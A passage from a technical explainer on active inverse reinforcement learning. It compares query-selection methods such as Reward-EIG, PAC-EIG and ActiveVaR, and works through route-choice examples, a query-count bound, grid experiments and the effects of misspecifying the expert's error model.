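Both safety-aware policies are safer than the expert, which matching alone would not have achieved. The calculation is only as reliable as the transition probabilities given to the model checker, and it covers only the cells the designer has marked as unsafe. A policy that meets the safety limit may be unable to match the expert's feature expectations. In that case, Zhou and Li give up the fixed tolerance and look for the safe policy that performs as closely to the expert as possible, which keeps the safety limit but loses the bound on the gap to the expert.

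## Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

If route C might close, the learner can ask the expert to choose between A and B before the expert leaves. Suppose the learner's prior on w₁, the weight on speed, is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. The answer has no value while C is open, because C is the best route at every weight in this range. If C closes, a learner that picks A or B without asking has an average regret of 0.05. One answer from an expert who always takes the better route removes this regret. The noisy expert with a temperature of 0.1 sometimes takes the worse route, so a learner that follows one of its answers still has an average regret of 0.022.

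Even the error-free answer only shows which half of the interval contains w₁. A more exact value would not change the choice between A and B, so the learner does not need to ask for it unless the routes change again. A learner's questions depend on its acquisition function, the score it uses to choose the next query.

### Information about the reward and about the action

In August 2025, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues presented two acquisition functions in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner is given the full MDP except the reward, and it starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each query, it picks a starting state, and the expert demonstrates a single action or a whole trajectory from there. The learner then updates its distribution by Bayes' rule to get the posterior.

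The update requires a model of the expert's errors. In this model, the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and β is one divided by the temperature. The learner knows β.

Reward-EIG scores a starting state s₀ by the expected information gain about the reward,

I(τ; r | s₀, D),

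where τ is the demonstration the expert would give, r is the reward and D is the data so far. This is the average amount by which the demonstration would reduce the entropy of the posterior.

PAC-EIG measures information about the learner's actions instead. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the goal is a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1−δ under the posterior. For every state s and alternative action a, the immediate regret of the learner's policy π is

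max{0, Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,π(s))},

the return it loses by taking its own action once instead of a, with optimal behavior afterwards. The learner's action is correct relative to a if this is zero, nearly correct if it is positive but below (1−γ)ε, and wrong otherwise. If E lists these categories for all states and alternatives, the PAC-EIG score is I(τ; E | s₀, D).

Suppose the road network also has a junction where only A and B are open. The table gives the bits of information in one choice by the noisy expert, if an immediate regret below 0.05 counts as nearly correct.

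| Routes the expert can choose from | Reward-EIG | PAC-EIG | Weighted PAC-EIG, if the vehicle never reaches the A–B junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0 |

PAC-EIG covers every state, including those the vehicle never visits, so it still gives the A–B question a positive score. The weighted version multiplies each state's immediate regret by the expected discounted number of visits to that state under the learner's policy. If the policy never visits a state, the weighted regret there is zero, so there is nothing to learn about it.

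The weighting has less effect on states that the vehicle rarely visits. If the vehicle reaches the A–B junction on 1% of trips, the weighted regret there is never large enough for a choice to count as wrong. But the learner still distinguishes correct choices from nearly correct ones, so the A–B question's score falls only from 0.15 to 0.14 bits.

PAC-EIG compares the learner's action with each alternative separately because the simpler approach, measuring information about total regret, can fail. Bajgar and colleagues describe a state with one action that returns 0 and two others that return +50 and −100, where the learner doesn't know which of the two is which. Guessing between them would return −25 on average, so the learner takes the action that returns 0. Because its regret is then certain to be 50, an acquisition function based on information about regret would give this state a score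 of zero, even though asking the expert could gain the learner 50.

### Why the learner cannot keep asking forever

The bound on the number of queries combines a minimum information gain per query with a limit on the total information. Until some policy meets the PAC goal, every policy has a regret of at least ε with probability above δ.

1. If the learner lost less than (1−γ)ε in every state, its discounted losses would add up to less than ε. Whenever its regret is at least ε, it therefore loses at least (1−γ)ε in some state.
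2. There are |S| states, so in at least one of them this happens with probability at least δ/|S|. In that state, some alternative action a′ is better than the learner's by at least (1−γ)ε with probability at least δ/(|S|(|A|−1)), where |A| is the number of actions.
3. The learner always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so its action is optimal with probability at least 1/|A|. Both possibilities are therefore still open.
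4. They predict different behavior. If the learner's action is optimal, the expert takes it at least as often as a′. If a′ is better by (1−γ)ε or more, the expert takes a′ at least exp(β(1−γ)ε) times as often as the learner's action.

Pinsker's inequality converts a difference between two probability distributions into a minimum amount of information. Asking in this state yields at least

δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A|−1)³|S|)

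in expectation. E has three possible values for each combination of a state, an action the learner might take there and an alternative. Its initial entropy is therefore at most log 3 · |S||A|(|A|−1). Dividing by the minimum gain shows that the expected number of queries is at most

4 log 3 · |A|³(|A|−1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²).

For a 10×10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion queries. In an experiment, the weighted version reached the same goal within 50 queries. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim the bound is tight, and its main use is to show that learning cannot stall before the policy is good enough. The argument does not carry over to Reward-EIG, because a reward that can take any real value has no finite initial entropy to use up. A learner could keep refining its estimate of the reward without improving its policy.

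### Entropy and the jail

A simpler rule is to ask where the expert's behavior is hardest to predict. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a version of this in 2023, which adds up the entropy of the predicted actions along a trajectory. But the entropy of an answer has two parts:

H(answer) = I(answer; reward) + average entropy of the answer if the reward were known.

At the A–B junction, the entropy is 1 bit, but only 0.19 bits of it are information about the reward. The other 0.81 bits are noise from the expert.

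Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a goal worth 100, three types of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a "jail" cell that the agent can't leave. All five actions have the same effect in jail, so the expert picks one at random. That choice has the maximum entropy, 2.32 bits, but gives no information about the reward. With the entropy rule, the learner asked for a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. With either Reward-EIG or the regret-based version, it found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 random instances.

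Lopes, Melo and Montesano's earlier 2009 rule uses the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the expert's action probabilities. It does not count the expert's noise as uncertainty, but it can still select a question that is irrelevant to the decision. In one example, the learner knows which action is best in a state but not whether it is worth 5 or 7, and the other action is worth 1. The rule scores this state at 1 bit, but scores a second state, where the learner doesn't know which action is better, at only 0.86. The example depends on treating very similar probabilities as different, since with β = 2 the expert takes the best action more than 99.9% of the time in either case. The experiments used ten probability buckets, which would put both probabilities in the same bucket and reduce the first score to zero.

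### Asking where the loss could be large

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) scores each state by how much the learner's policy might lose when starting there. Its method, ActiveVaR, draws many rewards from the posterior and calculates the learner's regret under each one, for every possible starting state. A state's value at risk is a high quantile of its regrets, such as the 95th percentile. The learner asks about the state with the highest value at risk and stops when no state exceeds a chosen threshold.

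The stopping rule gives the learner a bound on its regret, provided the posterior is right. Brown and colleagues consider the bounds of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire too loose to use in practice. In their simulated table-setting tasks, where a robot learns where to put a vase or a spoon, the value at risk stayed above the actual worst-case placement error. However, they generated the demonstrations from rewards of the same form that the robot assumed.

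One example shows how selecting questions by value at risk can avoid questions about irrelevant uncertainty. On a small grid, every path from the cells on the right crosses a blue cell. After one question there, the entropy rule selects another about the same area, although no answer could help the agent avoid blue. ActiveVaR next selects a question about a yellow cell that the agent can avoid. In a grid with sparse rewards, choosing questions at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

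But a high possible regret from a starting state doesn't mean that the mistake happens there. In a counterexample by Bajgar and colleagues, the first state has two actions, which earn +2 and −2 and both lead to a second state, where the two actions earn +10 and −10. The learner knows these amounts but not which action earns which. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible regret is 4 + 0.9·20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first.

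If trips start equally often in either state, the average regret is 6 + 5γ = 10.5 before any question. Learning the right action in the first state reduces it to 9.5, while learning the right action in the second reduces it to 1. (The printed example gives half of the two largest regrets and an initial average of 6 + 10γ, but neither error affects the comparison.)

PAC-EIG handles this case better if ε is large enough to tolerate a mistake in the first state, because it then selects the second. For a small ε, Bajgar and colleagues expect it to score the two states equally, since both need an answer before the policy meets the goal. PAC-EIG does not account for how far an immediate regret exceeds the threshold for counting as wrong.

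### The grid experiments

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on two kinds of random grid, with 16 instances of each. Every cell had its own random reward, so an answer about one cell did not reveal other cells' rewards through shared features.

On the 10×10 grid, the learner's trips could start in only two cells, and each query returned a single action. With weighted PAC-EIG, the learner reached both zero true regret and the PAC goal (ε = δ = 0.1) by query 50. Unweighted PAC-EIG performed about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, and all three did worse than the weighted version. The improvement therefore came from concentrating on the states the learner would visit, since measuring regret instead of reward was not enough by itself.

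On the 8×8 grid, trips were equally likely to start anywhere. Reward-EIG and the regret-based scores left similar uncertainty about the reward and led to policies with similar regret. ActiveVaR roughly matched them, while the other earlier methods did worse. The action-entropy rule made little progress after about 50 queries because it kept selecting states where several actions were about equally good.

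The two objectives thus diverged much more when the learner needed only part of the grid than when it needed all of it. The tests used small environments and a simulated expert whose errors matched the learner's assumptions exactly, so they don't show how the methods would handle a person's mistakes.

### Larger problems and new environments

Bayesian methods also take a lot of computation. On the 10×10 grid, sampling from the posterior took up to about five minutes per query, while calculating the scores took almost no time. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replace the sampling with a neural network that approximates the posterior over Q*. In grid tests with Reward-EIG, this performed nearly as well as the slower method. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states, the learner started with one demonstration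 and chose each query from 100 candidate states. Both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR substantially outperformed random queries. The active-learning tests did not include PAC-EIG, so its advantage on the 10×10 grid remains untested in larger problems.

Villin and colleagues' learner chooses the environment for each demonstration, which is the kind of query needed when a road might close. For each environment, it calculates how strongly the best behavior depends on each possible change in the reward weights. Where behavior is more sensitive to a change, a demonstration reveals more about it, and an error in estimating it also hurts performance more. After trying all environments in turn, the learner therefore requests demonstrations in whichever environment would add most to the information it already has.

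After that phase, the regret bound does not depend on the number of environments. If the learner instead keeps cycling through them, the bound grows in proportion to their number, because many demonstrations may be redundant.

Choosing between environments made no difference when all ten revealed the same information, but it helped when some were much more alike than others. In the second case, the worst regret in unseen environments was 0.196 when the learner used the environments in turn, 0.136 when it spent a third of its budget on the initial phase before choosing, and 0.126 when it chose from the start. The theorem does not cover the version that did best, because the proof requires the initial phase.

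In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that using the mazes in turn reached with 100. The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in these mazes, which shows that the reachable cells are equally good, because the agent can move between cells and an expert who valued some of them more would spend more time there. The expert also acts at random in the jail, but would do so whatever the reward.

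### What a wrong model of the expert costs

Feature matching aims for the expert's performance, while these methods aim for the best possible performance. The difference matters even when the expert has the right values. With true weights of (0.45, 0.55) and a temperature of 0.1, the expert sometimes takes A or B, so it averages 0.565 and has a regret of 0.035. A learner that matches the expert has the same regret. A learner that infers the weights and treats the A and B trips as errors takes C every time and has no regret.

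To choose which demonstrations to ask for, the learner needs to know how the expert makes errors. Suppose the expert's temperature is 0.1 but the learner assumes 0.01. At the A–B junction, the expert takes B on about 73% of trips and A on 27%. The true difference in value is 0.10, but the learner infers a difference of only 0.01. It still ranks B above A, but it treats A as nearly correct rather than as an error.

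A consistent mistake is worse. If the true weight on speed is 0.7 and the expert always takes C, a learner that assumes small random errors becomes confident that C is optimal. It may then report that it has met the PAC goal, although its regret is 0.1. More demonstrations from the same expert at that junction only increase the learner's confidence. Feature matching produces the same behavior, but its guarantee still holds because it bounds only the gap between the learner and the expert.

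A more detailed model of the expert can help if it describes the expert's errors correctly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies a robot that shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. Its model of the person specifies how much each feature influences the answer to each question, with zero influence for features the person ignores. The robot still picks the question that gives the most information about the reward weights, as Reward-EIG does. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to experts who don't fit the assumed model, but the guarantee then includes an additional error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under that model.

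Feature matching cannot directly use demonstrations from starting states the learner chose. It requires the expert's feature expectations averaged over the MDP's own starting-state distribution, and these demonstrations give a different average. The learner would have to reweight them by how often episodes start in each state, and it would still have no data for starting states it never asked about.
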